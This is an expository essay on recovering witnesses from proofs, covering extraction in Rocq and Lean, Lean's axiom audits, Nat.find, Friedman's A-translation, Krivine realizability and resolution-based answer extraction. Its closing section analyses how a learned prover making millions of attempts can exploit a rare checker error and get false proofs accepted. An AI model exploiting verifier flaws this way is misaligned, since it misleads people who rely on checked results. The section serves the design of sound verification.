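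Since x² − 2 increases for positive x, a simpler proof works. It takes two points that divide the interval into thirds. The function is larger at the right-hand point, so its values at the two points can't both be zero. If we compute both values precisely enough, either the left one is negative or the right one is positive, and in each case we can discard a third of the interval. The program extracted from this proof gave the second approximation in 16 seconds, but each further approximation took about three times as long as the one before. Even after more rewriting, the practical limit was three correct digits.

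Letouzey and Schwichtenberg then wrote a new formalization designed for extraction. It used the same method for increasing functions, but reduced fractions to lowest terms and stated how far to carry each calculation for a given precision. The extracted program computed more than 40 digits of √2 in under three minutes. To save time, they had left several facts in Prop as axioms. Extraction erases these, so proving them later would not have changed the program.

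Cruz-Filipe and Letouzey suspect that repeated work explains much of the original program's slowness. A mathematician can use the same induction hypothesis twice in one step without extra work, but the extracted program may then call itself twice in that step, which can mean 2^n calls over n steps. A programmer would compute the value once and store it, but here someone has to find the repetition in the proof and rewrite that part of the proof.

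Extraction can slow down even code designed to be fast. *Verified Purely Functional Catenable Real-Time Deques* (2025) describes a data structure, verified in Rocq, whose design guarantees that every operation takes at most a fixed amount of time. Extraction to OCaml erased all the proofs, but the resulting program no longer met that limit.

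## Do proofs written in Lean yield witnesses?

AI systems write much of their formal mathematics in Lean, and the existence property doesn't cover most of it. Lean's core logic is constructive, but its standard library adds axioms that imply excluded middle and so make Lean a classical theory. The argument about G from Peano arithmetic then also applies to Lean, so Lean proves some existence claims about numbers without proving them for any particular number.

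Many Lean proofs contain a witness. Whether we can extract it depends on how the author stated the claim and where the proof uses classical axioms.

### Why ∃ hides its witness

Like Rocq, Lean separates propositions from data, and its ∃ is a proposition. A proof h of "there is an x with p(x)" is a pair whose first half is the witness, but Lean rejects `h.1`, the usual way to get the first half of a pair. It also rejects a function that takes h apart and returns x.

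In Rocq, the witness is unavailable because extraction erases the proof. Lean also has a logical reason, proof irrelevance, which is the rule that any two proofs of the same proposition are equal. Lean's reference manual illustrates it with the claim that some number is greater than 0. One proof can use 1 as the witness and another can use 2. Proof irrelevance makes these proofs equal, so a function that returned the witness from a proof would have to return the same number for both, and 1 would equal 2.

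We can still use the witness inside another proof. If a proposition q follows from p(x) whatever x is, Lean lets us take h apart to prove q. This is Gentzen's elimination rule for ∃.

To keep the witness, we have to state the claim as data. The type `{ n : Nat // p n }` contains pairs of a number n and a proof of p(n), much like the type with braces in Rocq's sorting theorem. Pairs with different numbers are different, so a function can safely return the number.

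### The three axioms

Lean's kernel evaluates an expression by simplifying it with the rules of the logic, while the compiler erases types and proofs and runs what remains. According to Lean's textbook, *Theorem Proving in Lean 4*, the kernel can in principle simplify any closed expression for a natural number to a numeral if the expression uses no axioms. Axioms can prevent this because the logic has no rules for simplifying them.

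| Axiom | What it asserts | Evaluation in the kernel | Compiled code |
|---|---|---|---|
| `propext` | Propositions that imply each other are equal | Can get stuck | Runs |
| `Quot.sound` | Related elements become equal when we group them into classes | Can get stuck | Runs |
| `Classical.choice` | From a proof that a type is not empty, we get an element of it | Can get stuck | Runs only if the axiom appears just in proofs |

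With `propext` we can prove that the proposition "True and True" equals "True". Lean lets us use such an equation to convert a value from one type to another. In the textbook's example, the value is the number 0 and the conversion doesn't change it. But the kernel has no rule for simplifying this conversion, so it stops before reaching 0. The compiled program ignores the conversion and prints 0.

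`Quot.sound` lets us treat 4 and 11 as the same element when we only care about remainders on division by 7. It also implies that two functions are equal if they agree on every input, as f(x) = x and g(x) = 0 + x do. If we use the equation f = g in a conversion, the kernel gets stuck again, but the compiled code still runs.

`Classical.choice` is different because it produces data. It takes a proof that a type is not empty and returns an element of that type. By proof irrelevance, the proof carries no information about which element to return, so no program can implement this. Lean rejects a definition that uses choice to produce data unless its author marks it `noncomputable`.

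Lean has no separate axiom for excluded middle. The library derives it from these three axioms by an argument that logicians call Diaconescu's theorem. Given a proposition P, we define two collections of propositions:

- U contains True, and it contains every proposition if P holds.
- V contains False, and it contains every proposition if P holds.

Neither collection is empty, so choice gives us a member u of U and a member v of V. Either P holds, or u is True and v is False, in which case u ≠ v. If P holds, U and V have the same members. The other two axioms then make them the same collection, so choice picks the same member from both, and u = v. So if u ≠ v, P fails. Therefore, P either holds or fails.

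Because of this derivation, a single use of excluded middle adds all three axioms to a theorem's audit. Colboubrani (2025) collected examples of audits that list no axioms, `propext` alone, `Quot.sound` alone, or all three.

### One claim in three forms

Consider the claim that some whole number has a square greater than 1,000. Here it is as a theorem with an explicit witness, as a theorem proved by contradiction, and as a definition that carries its witness:

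```
theorem explicit : ∃ n : Nat, 1000 < n * n :=
  ⟨40, by decide⟩

theorem indirect : ∃ n : Nat, 1000 < n * n :=
  Classical.byContradiction fun no_such_n => ...

def carried : { n : Nat // 1000 < n * n } :=
  ⟨40, by decide⟩
```

`by decide` makes Lean check by calculation that 1,000 < 1,600. The dots stand for an argument that doesn't identify a suitable n. If no square exceeded 1,000, the squares of 0, 1, 2, …, 1,001 would all lie between 0 and 1,000. But these are 1,002 different squares, and there are only 1,001 whole numbers in that range.

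The third form can also use classical axioms. We could keep 40 as the number but prove 1,000 < 1,600 with excluded middle, or we could use choice to get the number from `indirect`. The table includes both variants:

| Form | Axiom audit | `noncomputable` | What we can run |
|---|---|---|---|
| `explicit` | No axioms | Doesn't apply to theorems | Nothing, though we can read 40 in the proof term |
| `indirect` | All three | Doesn't apply to theorems | Nothing |
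| `carried` | No axioms | Not needed | A program that returns 40 |
| `carried`, with excluded middle in the proof about 40 | All three | Not needed | A program that returns 40 |
| `carried`, with the number chosen from `indirect` | All three | Required | Nothing |

The last row relies on `Classical.choose`, a function in Lean's *Init.Classical* that takes a proof of an existence claim and returns an object with the stated property. It does not recover the witness in the proof. Since `explicit` and `indirect` prove the same proposition, they are equal, so `Classical.choose` returns the same number for both. From the library, we can conclude only that the square of this number exceeds 1,000, not that the number is 40.

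Mathematicians who use Lean often work this way. The worked example in Imperial College London's *The axiom of choice* applies `Classical.choose` to the polynomial X⁵ + X + 37, using the fundamental theorem of algebra, which the Nijmegen group proved constructively. Lean's users get a root in one line but can't compute any of its digits. The example's file turns off compilation at the top because everything in it is noncomputable.

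### What the audit doesn't distinguish

Lean users run the axiom audit with `#print axioms`, which doesn't show what each axiom is for. In the table above, the audit gives the same result for a program that returns 40 and a definition that can't run.

Lean's *Axioms* has a similar example, the function `nextOdd`, which takes a number k and returns k if k is odd and k + 1 otherwise, together with a proof that the result is odd and is either k or k + 1. The proof uses the tactic `by_cases`, a proof-building command that splits an argument into the cases P and not P. `by_cases` relies on excluded middle, so the audit of `nextOdd` lists all three axioms. The function still compiles and correctly returns 5 for both 4 and 5. As in Rocq, t remains computable when the proof of A(t) uses classical reasoning.

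A constructive argument can also become a classical proof term in Lean, because a tactic can introduce the axiom of choice where it isn't needed. In July 2025, the mathematician Terence Tao proved in Lean that if each of the numbers 0 to N − 1 is a value of some function f, we can select one input for each. This requires only finitely many selections, so induction is enough without the axiom of choice, but the audit still listed `Classical.choice`. In the discussion on Lean's community forum, Tao and Liu (2025) traced the dependence to `linarith`, a tactic for proving inequalities.

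An audit with no axioms can mislead us in the other direction, since `explicit` has one but no Lean function can return its witness.

The audit is meant to find unfinished or unsound proofs. Lean's manual advises users to check that a theorem depends only on the three axioms above, which it calls "standard axioms of Lean's logic, and benign". Dependence on another axiom, `sorryAx`, would mean that part of the proof is missing, and a further axiom marks native evaluation, where a proof relies on the compiler as well as the kernel. This is good advice for deciding whether a theorem is proved, but the check doesn't show whether the proof yields a witness.

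A specification can't close this gap by demanding a constructive proof. *Can you prove that a proof doesn’t use a specific axiom?* (2026) explains that no Lean proposition can express "this theorem has a proof without choice", and that the audit inspects the proof term from outside the logic. Someone who wants a witness from a learned prover can instead ask for a definition whose type is something like `{ n : Nat // p n }` and require it to compile without the `noncomputable` marker. If the proofs must avoid choice too, Lean can compare each audit's result with an approved list and report an error when they differ.

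### Nat.find

For some claims, we can compute a witness even from `indirect`. Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, includes a function called `Nat.find`. It takes a proof that some natural number has a property p, and it returns the smallest such number. The code, which LeanSearch's *Mathlib.Data.Nat.Find* reproduces, amounts to this search, starting from 0:

```
find(m) = m             if p(m)
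          find(m + 1)   otherwise
```

The proof of existence only shows that the search ends, which Lean requires before it accepts the function. The compiler then erases the proof, so the result doesn't depend on whether the proof was constructive or what witness it contained. The search never uses the number 40. `Nat.find` returns 32 for both `explicit` and `indirect`, because 31² is 961 and 32² is 1,024.

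This is the same search that realizes Markov's principle, and it can be as slow as any blind search. It also works for claims about every x. If we have a classical proof that every n has an integer square root, we can apply `Nat.find` for each n and get a program that always finishes.

The kernel may be unable to run the search, since the proof that the search ends can contain axioms, but it can check the result. Mathlib has a theorem that `Nat.find` returns m exactly when p(m) holds and p fails for every smaller number. We can therefore confirm the answer 32 by testing 32 and the numbers below it.

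`Nat.find` requires p to be decidable, which in Lean means supplying data. An element of the type `Decidable P` is a proof of P or a proof of "not P", with a tag that tells a program which one it is, so the program can choose a branch of an "if". A program can't read such a tag from a proof of the proposition "P or not P", for the same reason that it can't read a witness from a proof of ∃.

The axiom of choice lets us treat every proposition in Lean as decidable. If we had a proof that the Collatz sequence from some n never reaches 1, we could then apply `Nat.find` to the property "the Collatz sequence from n never reaches 1". Lean would accept the definition only if we marked it `noncomputable`, because the program would have no test to run.

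### How much of Mathlib depends on choice

Mendoza-Smith (2026), in *Geometric Measurements of the Axiom of Choice in Neural Proof Embeddings*, traced the dependencies of every declaration (named theorem, definition and so on) in Mathlib. Of 471,260 declarations, 171,522 (about 36%) depend on `Classical.choice`. Mendoza-Smith studied 42,355 theorems more closely, all with proofs of at least two tactic steps, and 31,144 of them (about 74%) depend on choice. Single-step proofs are often for small utility lemmas, which use choice less often.

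Most of the 31,144 theorems depend on choice only indirectly. Only 30 use the axiom directly, and another 3,680 use a result that does. The remaining 27,434 depend on it through longer chains of results, and at most about one in ten of them contain an openly classical tactic such as `by_cases`. So we usually can't tell from reading a Mathlib proof whether it depends on choice.

Mendoza-Smith also trained a small neural network on the sequences of tactics in constructive proofs (those that don't depend on the axiom of choice), then used it to measure how unusual other proofs looked by comparison. Proofs two steps from the axiom looked more unusual than constructive proofs about 85% of the time. At nine or more steps, the figure was 51%, which is no better than chance. We would expect this if many theorems inherit choice from a distant lemma and could be proved without it. But the network's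 only input was the names of the tactics, so we can't identify those theorems from the result.

The study then tested whether automated provers do worse on classical theorems. It replaced the proofs of 251 theorems with `aesop`, a general-purpose search tactic, and allowed one minute per theorem. In a second test, a neural network called ReProver suggested eight first steps, and `aesop` tried to finish the proof from each.

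| Method | Constructive theorems solved (of 50) | Classical theorems solved (of 201) | Ratio of success rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| `aesop` | 10 (20.0%) | 3 (1.5%) | About 13 |
| ReProver and `aesop` | 11 (22.0%) | 9 (4.5%) | About 5 |

ReProver's suggestions did help with the classical theorems. When Mendoza-Smith swapped in suggestions meant for other theorems, the method solved none of them.

The gap may come from `aesop` itself. It couldn't prove even excluded middle until Mendoza-Smith supplied the relevant library theorem. Classical proofs in Mathlib also tend to be longer, and length alone predicts many of `aesop`'s failures. The ratios are rough because they rest on only three and nine successes on classical theorems, and they may not apply to stronger provers.

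In this study, "classical" describes the proof recorded in Mathlib. The theorem may have another proof without choice, as Tao's result about finitely many selections does, so 36% is an upper limit on the share of declarations that need choice. The label "constructive" doesn't guarantee a program, because it covers proofs that use `propext` and `Quot.sound`, as well as theorems like `explicit`, whose witness Lean hides.

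### The audit of an AI-written theorem

A large AI-written proof shows what an audit of research mathematics can look like. The theorem MIP\* = RE, from quantum complexity theory, implies that a referee with limited computing time can verify that a program halts by questioning two provers who share quantum entanglement. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\*=RE* (Lu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI agents, under human supervision, formalized one of the theorem's main components in 63 days. The resulting library contains 126,367 lines of Lean.

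The component is about a test that checks whether the two provers answer as if both were evaluating the same polynomial. If they pass with high probability, the theorem guarantees that there are two quantum measurements that have polynomials as outcomes and approximately reproduce the provers' answers. In Lean, the conclusion begins with "∃ G_A" and "∃ G_B", where G_A and G_B are the measurements.

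The project ran an automatic audit whenever someone changed the Lean code. The audit rejected unfinished proofs and any axioms other than `propext`, `Classical.choice` and `Quot.sound`. Because it allowed `Classical.choice`, passing the audit supports the theorem's truth but doesn't show whether anyone could compute the measurements.

One lemma in the proof starts from a measurement that is nearly made up of projections (a kind of matrix that equals its own square) and constructs true projections close to it. The construction depends on a real number ζ that bounds the error, with separate cases for ζ = 0, for ζ between 0 and 1/4, and for larger ζ. No program can decide whether an arbitrary real number is 0, so the construction can't run as written, even though a mathematician would call it explicit.

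`Nat.find` doesn't help here either, because the measurements consist of matrices of complex numbers and the theorem compares real-valued errors with a bound, which raises the same problem. This doesn't matter for the theorem's main use, since a proof of another proposition can use the measurements without anyone computing them. Thomas Vidick has since completed a machine-checked proof of MIP\* = RE on top of the library.

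## Can a witness be recovered from a classical proof?

In arithmetic we can recover a witness from any classical proof of ∃x A(x), provided that A is decidable. Harvey Friedman published a short method for this in 1978. It rewrites the classical proof as a constructive one in two stages, and normalization or realizability then gives the witness as usual.

### Stage one: double negation

HA cannot prove "P or not P" for every P, but it can always prove "not not (P or not P)". Suppose "P or not P" were false. Then P would be false, since P would make "P or not P" true. But then "not P" would hold, which also makes "P or not P" true, a contradiction.

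The double-negation translation, which goes back to Gödel and Gentzen, applies this idea to whole proofs. *Friedman's A-Translation* (Selinger, 1992) uses a version that puts "not not" in front of every equation, every "or" and every "there is" in a statement. If PA proves a statement, HA proves its translation, because the classical steps become constructively valid and HA proves the translations of all the axioms about numbers. For example, the translation of an induction axiom is induction for a different formula.

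A PA proof of ∃x f(x) = 0 therefore becomes an HA proof of "not not ∃x f(x) = 0". This shows that assuming there is no witness leads to a contradiction, but it doesn't supply one. Markov's principle would allow us to infer ∃x f(x) = 0 from the double negation, but HA can't prove that principle.

### Stage two: replacing falsity with the claim

Write E for the claim we want. Since "not" means "implies falsity", the first stage has proved this:

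(E implies falsity) implies falsity

Friedman replaced falsity with E throughout the proof, which gives a proof of "(E implies E) implies E". Since E implies E, we can conclude E. Logicians call this the A-translation, because A is the usual letter for the statement that replaces falsity.

For example, let f be a function that HA can calculate and whose only values are 0 and 1, and let E be the claim that some x has f(x) ≤ f(2x + 1). A classical proof splits on whether f ever takes the value 0. If f(y) = 0 for some y, then y is a witness, because 0 ≤ f(2y + 1). If f is never 0, then f(1) = 1, and 0 is a witness. No program can decide for every such f which case holds, so this proof doesn't give us a witness.

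The left column below is a constructive proof that E is not false, and the right column is what it becomes after the substitution:

| Proof of "not not E" | After replacing falsity with E |
|---|---|
| Assume that E implies falsity. | E implies E, so we need no assumption. |
| If f(y) = 0 for some y, then E holds with x = y, and falsity follows. | If f(y) = 0 for some y, then E holds with x = y. |
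| If f(1) = 0, falsity follows from the line above. | If f(1) = 0, then E holds with x = 1. |
| If f(1) = 1, then E holds with x = 0, and falsity follows. | If f(1) = 1, then E holds with x = 0. |
| Either way, falsity follows. | Either way, E holds. |

The right column contains a program:

```
witness = 1   if f(1) = 0
          0   otherwise
```

The undecidable question about all values of f has become a question about f(1), the only value that the proof used.

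The general method also replaces each equation s = t with "s = t or E". This is needed because falsity implies every statement in HA, so after the substitution, E must imply every statement too. If the claim is ∃x f(x) = 0, the method still works, because E follows from either part of "f(x) = 0 or E".

The translation causes trouble if A(x) is a statement such as "for every y, f(x, y) = 0", which it turns into "for every y, f(x, y) = 0 or E". Classically, it follows that either f(x, y) = 0 for every y, or E holds, but we can't conclude this constructively because it would mean settling infinitely many cases at once. So A must be decidable, or more exactly, a property that HA can test by calculation. Selinger shows that every formula without "for every" or "there is" can be written as an equation of this kind.

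### What the two arithmetics share

The method also works when the claim mentions an unspecified number x. We can therefore take a PA proof of "for every x there is a y with A(x, y)", drop the "for every x", translate what remains, and put the "for every x" back. So PA and HA prove the same statements of this form when A is decidable. Selinger's example is the theorem that there are infinitely many primes, which would have a constructive proof even if the only proof we had began with "suppose not".

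By Church's rule, HA's proof then yields a program that computes y from x. No such program exists for the halting example, but the example is not a counterexample because its condition is undecidable.

The second stage by itself establishes Markov's rule: if HA proves "not not ∃x A(x)" and A is decidable, then HA proves ∃x A(x). Markov's principle is stronger because it asserts the implication inside the theory, even when "not not ∃x A(x)" is only an assumption, whereas Friedman's method needs a finished proof to rewrite. Leivant (1985) reports in *Syntactic translations and provably recursive functions* that Kreisel had already established the rule for various constructive theories in 1958. Selinger describes the earlier proofs of the shared-theorems result as much more painful.

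Applying the translation directly produces cluttered programs, because it adds negations even where the proof was already constructive. In 2002, Ulrich Berger, Wilfried Buchholz and Helmut Schwichtenberg published a refined version that adds them only where the form of the statements requires it. *On the Limits of Recursive Characterizations in the Refined A-Translation* (Wiesnet, 2026) lists applications of the refined version, most of them carried out in Minlog. They include the integer square root, the greatest common divisor and Higman's lemma, which says that in any infinite list of words over a finite alphabet, some word contains an earlier one with its letters in the same order. Wiesnet also proves that no program can decide exactly which formulas the refined method could handle. Minlog's simple grammatical test therefore misses some, although no known application needs them.

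### Going back to an earlier choice

We can also run the classical proof without rewriting it. This requires a programming instruction called call/cc ("call with current continuation"), which saves the current state of a computation so that the program can return to it later. In 1990, Timothy Griffin noticed that the type of call/cc is a classical law, "((A implies B) implies A) implies A", from which excluded middle follows. Jean-Louis Krivine built classical realizability on this discovery.

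When the program reaches "P or not P", it saves its state and continues as if "not P" were true. It keeps this assumption unless a later step produces a realizer of P, in which case it returns to the saved state and continues with P, using that realizer.

In the example above, P is "f(y) = 0 for some y". The program first assumes "not P" and outputs 0 as a candidate. To justify this candidate, it needs f(1) = 1, so it computes f(1). If f(1) = 1, the program stops with the witness 0. If f(1) = 0, the number 1 realizes P, so the program goes back, continues with y = 1, and outputs 1. The A-translation gave the same answers.

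The first candidate from a classical realizer can be wrong. Miquel warns in *An introduction to Krivine realizability*, "never trust a classical realizer!" We have to test the candidate and, if it fails, run the justification that comes with it, which contains a hidden jump back to an earlier state. Miquel (2011), in *Existential Witness Extraction in Classical Realizability and via a Negative Translation*, proves that for claims of the form ∃x f(x) = 0 this process always ends with a correct witness.

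Miquel tried it on the claim that some x has f(x) ≤ f(2x + 1), this time for functions with any whole numbers as values. The classical proof takes an x at which f is smallest. Such an x exists, but no program can find it for every f. With f(x) = |x − 1000|, the program went through these candidates:

0, 1, 3, 7, 15, 31, 63, 127, 255, 511, 1023

Each time f(2x + 1) was smaller than f(x), the program went back and tried 2x + 1 instead. It stopped at 1023, where f(x) is 23 and f(2x + 1) is 1,047. The smallest value of f is at 1000, which the program never tried. Trying every number in order from 0 would find the smaller witness 667, but only after 667 failures, compared with ten here. So this classical proof contained useful information about where to look, even though the program could not find the number the proof described.

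### Miquel's comparison

Miquel shows that the two methods are essentially the same. A suitable double-negation translation turns Krivine's program into the one that Friedman's method would produce, and both try the same candidates in this example. They differ in how convenient the programs are:

| | Friedman's translation | Krivine's realizability |
|---|---|---|
| Result | A constructive proof | A program that uses call/cc |
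| Size | Much larger than the original proof | Close to the original proof |
| Extra cost of classical logic | Slows the constructive steps too | Falls on the classical steps |
| Reasoning about the result | Ordinary BHK reading | Needs Krivine's own theory |
| Running it | Ordinary functional languages | Needs a special interpreter |

Miquel prefers Krivine's method because most steps in a typical classical proof are constructive. The run above used call/cc once and went back ten times, but it passed arguments to functions 419 times. These figures come from a program in which Miquel wrote the part for the smallest value by hand. The program extracted from a full formal proof tried the same candidates but was much bigger and quite inefficient.

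Friedman's method produces a constructive proof that a kernel can check again, an advantage that the speed comparison leaves out.

Miquel also wrote an extraction module for Coq based on Krivine's method. The module accepts classical proofs as long as the classical reasoning stays in Prop. It replaces some library theorems with faster hand-written programs, but these cover only a small part of Coq's standard library.

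### Where recovery has to fail

Let C be any statement, and consider this claim:

∃x ((x = 1 and C) or (x = 0 and not C))

This claim has the same form as the one about G, which PA proves without proving any instance. Excluded middle proves the claim in the same way for every C, so the proof contains no information about whether C is true. A method that always found the correct witness would settle every question in mathematics. For example, if C is "program e halts", the method would solve the halting problem.

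For C, Miquel suggests the Riemann hypothesis in the 2011 paper, and Goldbach's conjecture or the continuum hypothesis in the slides. The continuum hypothesis is that no set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of real numbers. The usual axioms of set theory neither prove nor refute it, so they prove the existence claim without proving it for 0 or for 1.

Krivine's method still produces a program here. The program outputs 0, as if C were false, and changes its answer to 1 only if it receives a realizer of C. For arithmetical claims with an undecidable A, Miquel describes a similar procedure called "the method of the kamikaze". This procedure prints each candidate and then tries to refute it. Miquel proves that a correct witness appears after finitely many steps, but nothing marks it as correct. After printing it, the program may crash, run forever or print wrong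 numbers.

### Lists of candidates

Jacques Herbrand's theorem of 1930 applies when A contains no "for every" or "there is", and classical logic proves ∃x A(x) from axioms that assert no existence. It guarantees a finite list of terms t₁, …, tₙ for which classical logic proves "A(t₁) or … or A(tₙ)" from the same axioms. If we treat C as a single unanalysed statement, the list for the claim above is 0 and 1. Similarly, the short proof about irrational powers gives a list of two pairs. If we can test A, we can find a witness by testing each term in the list.

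When the witness has to work for every y, later candidates may depend on how earlier ones failed. Let f again take only the values 0 and 1, and consider the claim that some x has f(x) ≤ f(y) for every y. We can try 0 first. If someone finds a y with f(y) < f(0), then f(y) is 0, so y is a witness. Two candidates are enough, although no program can decide in advance whether we will need the second.

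### Bounds from proof mining

In the 1950s, Kreisel proposed looking for this kind of hidden information in existing proofs. Ulrich Kohlenbach and others later developed the idea into proof mining, which uses variants of the translations above to obtain numerical bounds from classical proofs in analysis.

If no term in a sequence of fractions between 0 and 1 is larger than the one before, a classical theorem implies that from some position n onwards, all the terms are within 1/10 of each other. No program can find such an n for every sequence. For any program, there is a sequence that stays at 1 until the program halts and then drops to 0, so finding n for all of these sequences would solve the halting problem.

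But suppose we only need the terms to stay within 1/10 of each other for the next 1,000 positions. Then one of n = 0, 1,000, 2,000, …, 9,000 must work. Otherwise the sequence would fall by more than 1/10 in each of ten stretches, for a total of more than 1. The bound of 9,000 holds for every such sequence, and we can test each candidate by comparing two fractions.

### From arithmetic to Lean

AI-written proofs in Lean use a much stronger theory than PA, but the methods also extend well beyond arithmetic:

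| Result | Classical theory covered | Choice covered |
|---|---|---|
| Friedman, 1978 | Higher-order arithmetic and Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory (ZF) | None |
| Krivine, 2001 | ZF | None |
| Krivine, 2003 | Second-order arithmetic | Dependent choice |
| Miquel, 2007 | The type theory behind Coq, with classical logic in Prop | None that produces data |

*Classically and intuitionistically provably recursive functions* (Friedman, 1978) shows that ZF proves the same programs halt on every input whether its logic is classical or intuitionistic. Dependent choice, in the third row, allows an infinite series of choices, each of which may depend on the one before. Krivine realized it with an extra instruction that converts pieces of a program into numbers.

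A set-theoretic proof of a claim about numbers can use the full axiom of choice without ruling out the recovery of a witness. Gödel's work on the axiom V = L implies that any statement of arithmetic provable in ZF with choice is also provable in ZF alone. Friedman's theorem then applies if the statement has the form the theorem requires.

*CIC + EM ⊢ Con(ZF)* (2026) proves in Lean that ZF is consistent, assuming excluded middle but not the axiom of choice. If ZF is consistent, it can't prove this itself, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, so Friedman's result for ZF doesn't cover everything Lean can prove. Miquel's result concerns a theory closer to Lean's, but it requires classical logic to stay inside `Prop`. Lean's `Classical.choice` breaks that condition because it takes a proof of a proposition and returns data.

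The form of the claim is often a more serious limit. Even if we could apply these methods to Lean, they wouldn't guarantee a witness for the 3-SAT result or the theorem from the MIP\* = RE project, because neither has a decidable condition.

When the condition is decidable, Lean users already have `Nat.find`, which tries each natural number in turn. To add anything, a translation of the classical proof would have to improve on this kind of search, as Miquel's program did by failing ten times instead of 667, or supply a constructive proof that the search ends.

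Searches of research preprints from 2025 and 2026 found no tool that applies the A-translation or classical realizability to Mathlib proofs. Such a tool may exist outside the preprint literature. The closest work removes the axiom of choice from proofs or studies their structure.

*Synthetic Differential Geometry in Lean* (2026) needed proofs without choice, because the geometry it formalizes is inconsistent with excluded middle. Replacing a Mathlib proof by hand was usually infeasible, because the use of choice could be far down a chain of one-line proofs that each cite other theorems. The project therefore graphed the dependencies from a theorem to the axiom to find the proofs that needed rewriting. This method removes unnecessary uses of choice, while a translation would also handle proofs that rely on classical logic.

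*Studying proof data with proof theory* (Aryal, 2026) compares the sizes of AI-written Lean proofs and their cut-free forms, but doesn't extract witnesses. Aryal compiled 96 of the 524 projects in OpenAI's library of AI-written mathematics. About 40% of the proofs were larger with their intermediate claims than without them, compared with 13% in Mathlib. Removing the intermediate claims inside such a proof should therefore often take little computation. Extraction would also have to process the Mathlib theorems that the proof cites, many of which depend on the axiom of choice.

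## What changes when a learned system writes the proof?

A valid constructive proof of existence yields a witness whether a mathematician or a learned system wrote it. The existence property of Heyting arithmetic (HA) means that normalizing any HA proof that some x has property A gives a witness. The author makes no difference because normalization, realizability and program extraction take only the proof as input.

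Using a learned system changes which proofs get written and how likely an invalid one is to get past the checker. In designed proof search, by comparison, people write the rules for the procedures that find proofs automatically, so they can also prove theorems about what those procedures produce.

### Search procedures that record the witness

Green, in *Theorem-Proving by Resolution as a Basis for Question-Answering Systems*, describes QA3, a program from the late 1960s that answered questions by proving theorems. QA3 used resolution, a method that assumes the opposite of the claim and derives a contradiction. Each step combines two statements by canceling a part that one asserts and the other denies. Green added a marker to the negated question to record what the search substitutes for the unknown. For the question "who is an animal?", the steps are:

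1. y is not an animal, or y is the answer. (The negated question, with the marker.)
2. x is not a man, or x is an animal. (A stored fact.)
3. x is not a man, or x is the answer. (From 1 and 2.)
4. Smith is a man. (A stored fact.)
5. Smith is the answer. (From 3 and 4.)

Without the marker, step 5 would be only a contradiction. The proof establishes a positive claim by contradiction, which constructive mathematicians reject in general, but here the marker preserves the witness.

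Resolution is a classical method, so it doesn't always produce a single witness. Given only that Smith or Jones is at work, and asked whether anyone is at work, QA3 returns "Smith or Jones". Herbrand's theorem guarantees this kind of list of candidates. Green proved that the answer always follows from the stored facts if we read such a list as an "or".

Such a list is less useful when the answer is a plan. *Application of Theorem Proving to Problem Solving* (Green, 1969) gives the example of a machine that starts at a and has to reach d. Action i takes it to b or c, but the axioms don't settle which. Action j leads from b to d, and action k leads from c to d. The search returns "i then j, or i then k", which doesn't tell the machine what to do after i. Green gives two remedies. One adds axioms for testing the machine's location, so that the answer can be "do i, then do j if you are at b,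 and otherwise k". The other makes the search discard any step that contains two incompatible answers. The second remedy alone would yield no plan here, because neither sequence of actions provably reaches d.

Even a single answer can be uninformative. If QA3 has stored the fact that every person at work has a desk, and someone asks for the desk of a person y, it returns f(y), where f is a name the program made up for "the desk that the fact mentions".

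Manna and Waldinger use resolution too, but their method turns a pair of answers into a program. One of their examples is dividing i by j, where i ≥ 0 and j > 0. The derivation reaches two partial results. If i < j, the quotient is 0. If j ≤ i, the quotient is one more than the quotient of i − j by j, which the proof may assume exists because i − j is smaller than i. Resolving the two results against each other gives an "if":

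```
div(i, j) = 0                  if i < j
            div(i − j, j) + 1  otherwise
```

The same proof also contains a program for the remainder. We extract it by recording what the proof substitutes for the remainder rather than for the quotient.

The logical rules in Manna and Waldinger's *Fundamentals Of Deductive Program Synthesis* (1992) are complete for classical logic, so they don't prevent a proof from splitting into cases on whether some program halts. But the output has to be a program that uses only tests its programming language provides, and no language provides a test for whether a program halts. Manna and Waldinger call a proof that meets this restriction "sufficiently constructive".

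### Logic programming

In logic programming, the rules of the search fix the form of the witness from the start. A program in a language such as Prolog is a collection of facts and rules, and running it means searching for a proof of a goal. Miller, Nadathur and colleagues (1991), in *Uniform Proofs as a Foundation for Logic Programming*, treat each logical word in the goal as an instruction:

| Goal | What the search does |
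|---|---|
| A and B | Proves A and proves B |
| A or B | Picks one side and proves it |
| There is an x with A(x) | Picks a term t and proves A(t) |
| D implies A | Adds D to the program and proves A |
| For every x, A(x) | Proves A(c) for a new name c |

A successful search for "there is an x with A(x)" therefore finds a witness. But the search can miss goals that follow from the program in classical logic. For example, suppose the program consists of "if p, then a has property q" and "if not p, then b has property q". Classical logic proves that something has property q, but it proves this for neither a nor b, so the search fails.

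Miller and colleagues avoid this by restricting the language. Horn clauses are facts and rules of the form "if these conditions hold, so does this fact", with no negation in the conditions. For programs of Horn clauses, they prove that the search can succeed whenever the goal follows in classical logic. A larger class, the hereditary Harrop formulas, has the same property for intuitionistic logic. These are Harrop formulas with a further restriction, which also applies to any hypothesis the search may add to the program. Without this restriction, the search would fail to prove "(p or q) implies (q or p)", because it would add "p or q" to the program and then have to prove either q or p, though neither follows from "p or q".

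### No such theorem for a learned prover

No comparable theorem covers the output of a learned prover. A neural network writes a proof by repeatedly choosing a likely next piece of text, and its training doesn't guarantee that the result is valid, let alone constructive, so every guarantee has to come from the checker. *Verify to Amplify* (2026) describes earlier work that relies on this division. It starts from a fixed verifier with a formal soundness guarantee and trains the prover to produce outputs that the verifier can certify.

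For a single proof, the loss is smaller than it sounds, because Green's theorem is about a procedure, and the program that carries it out can have bugs. A cautious user would want to check that program's proofs too.

A failed search, however, can be less informative when the prover is learned. If QA3 runs out of possible steps before it runs out of time or memory, it reports "insufficient information". Since resolution finds a proof whenever one exists, this report means that the stored facts neither prove nor refute the claim. When a learned prover fails, the statement may be false, unprovable or just hard to prove.

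### Selection for checking errors

Suppose a checker has an error that one attempt in a million happens to exploit. If a learned prover makes ten million attempts at a false statement during training, we should expect about ten false proofs. The chance of getting none is about 1 in 22,000. This can happen even if nobody looked for the error and the prover has no concept of cheating.

How much this matters depends on how many valid proofs the prover also finds. The table shows what to expect from ten million attempts at each kind of statement:

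| Statement | Valid proofs | False proofs | False share of accepted proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, with a valid proof in 1 of 100 attempts | 100,000 | 10 | 0.01% |
| True, with a valid proof in 1 of 10 million attempts | 1 | 10 | 91% |
| False | 0 | 10 | 100% |

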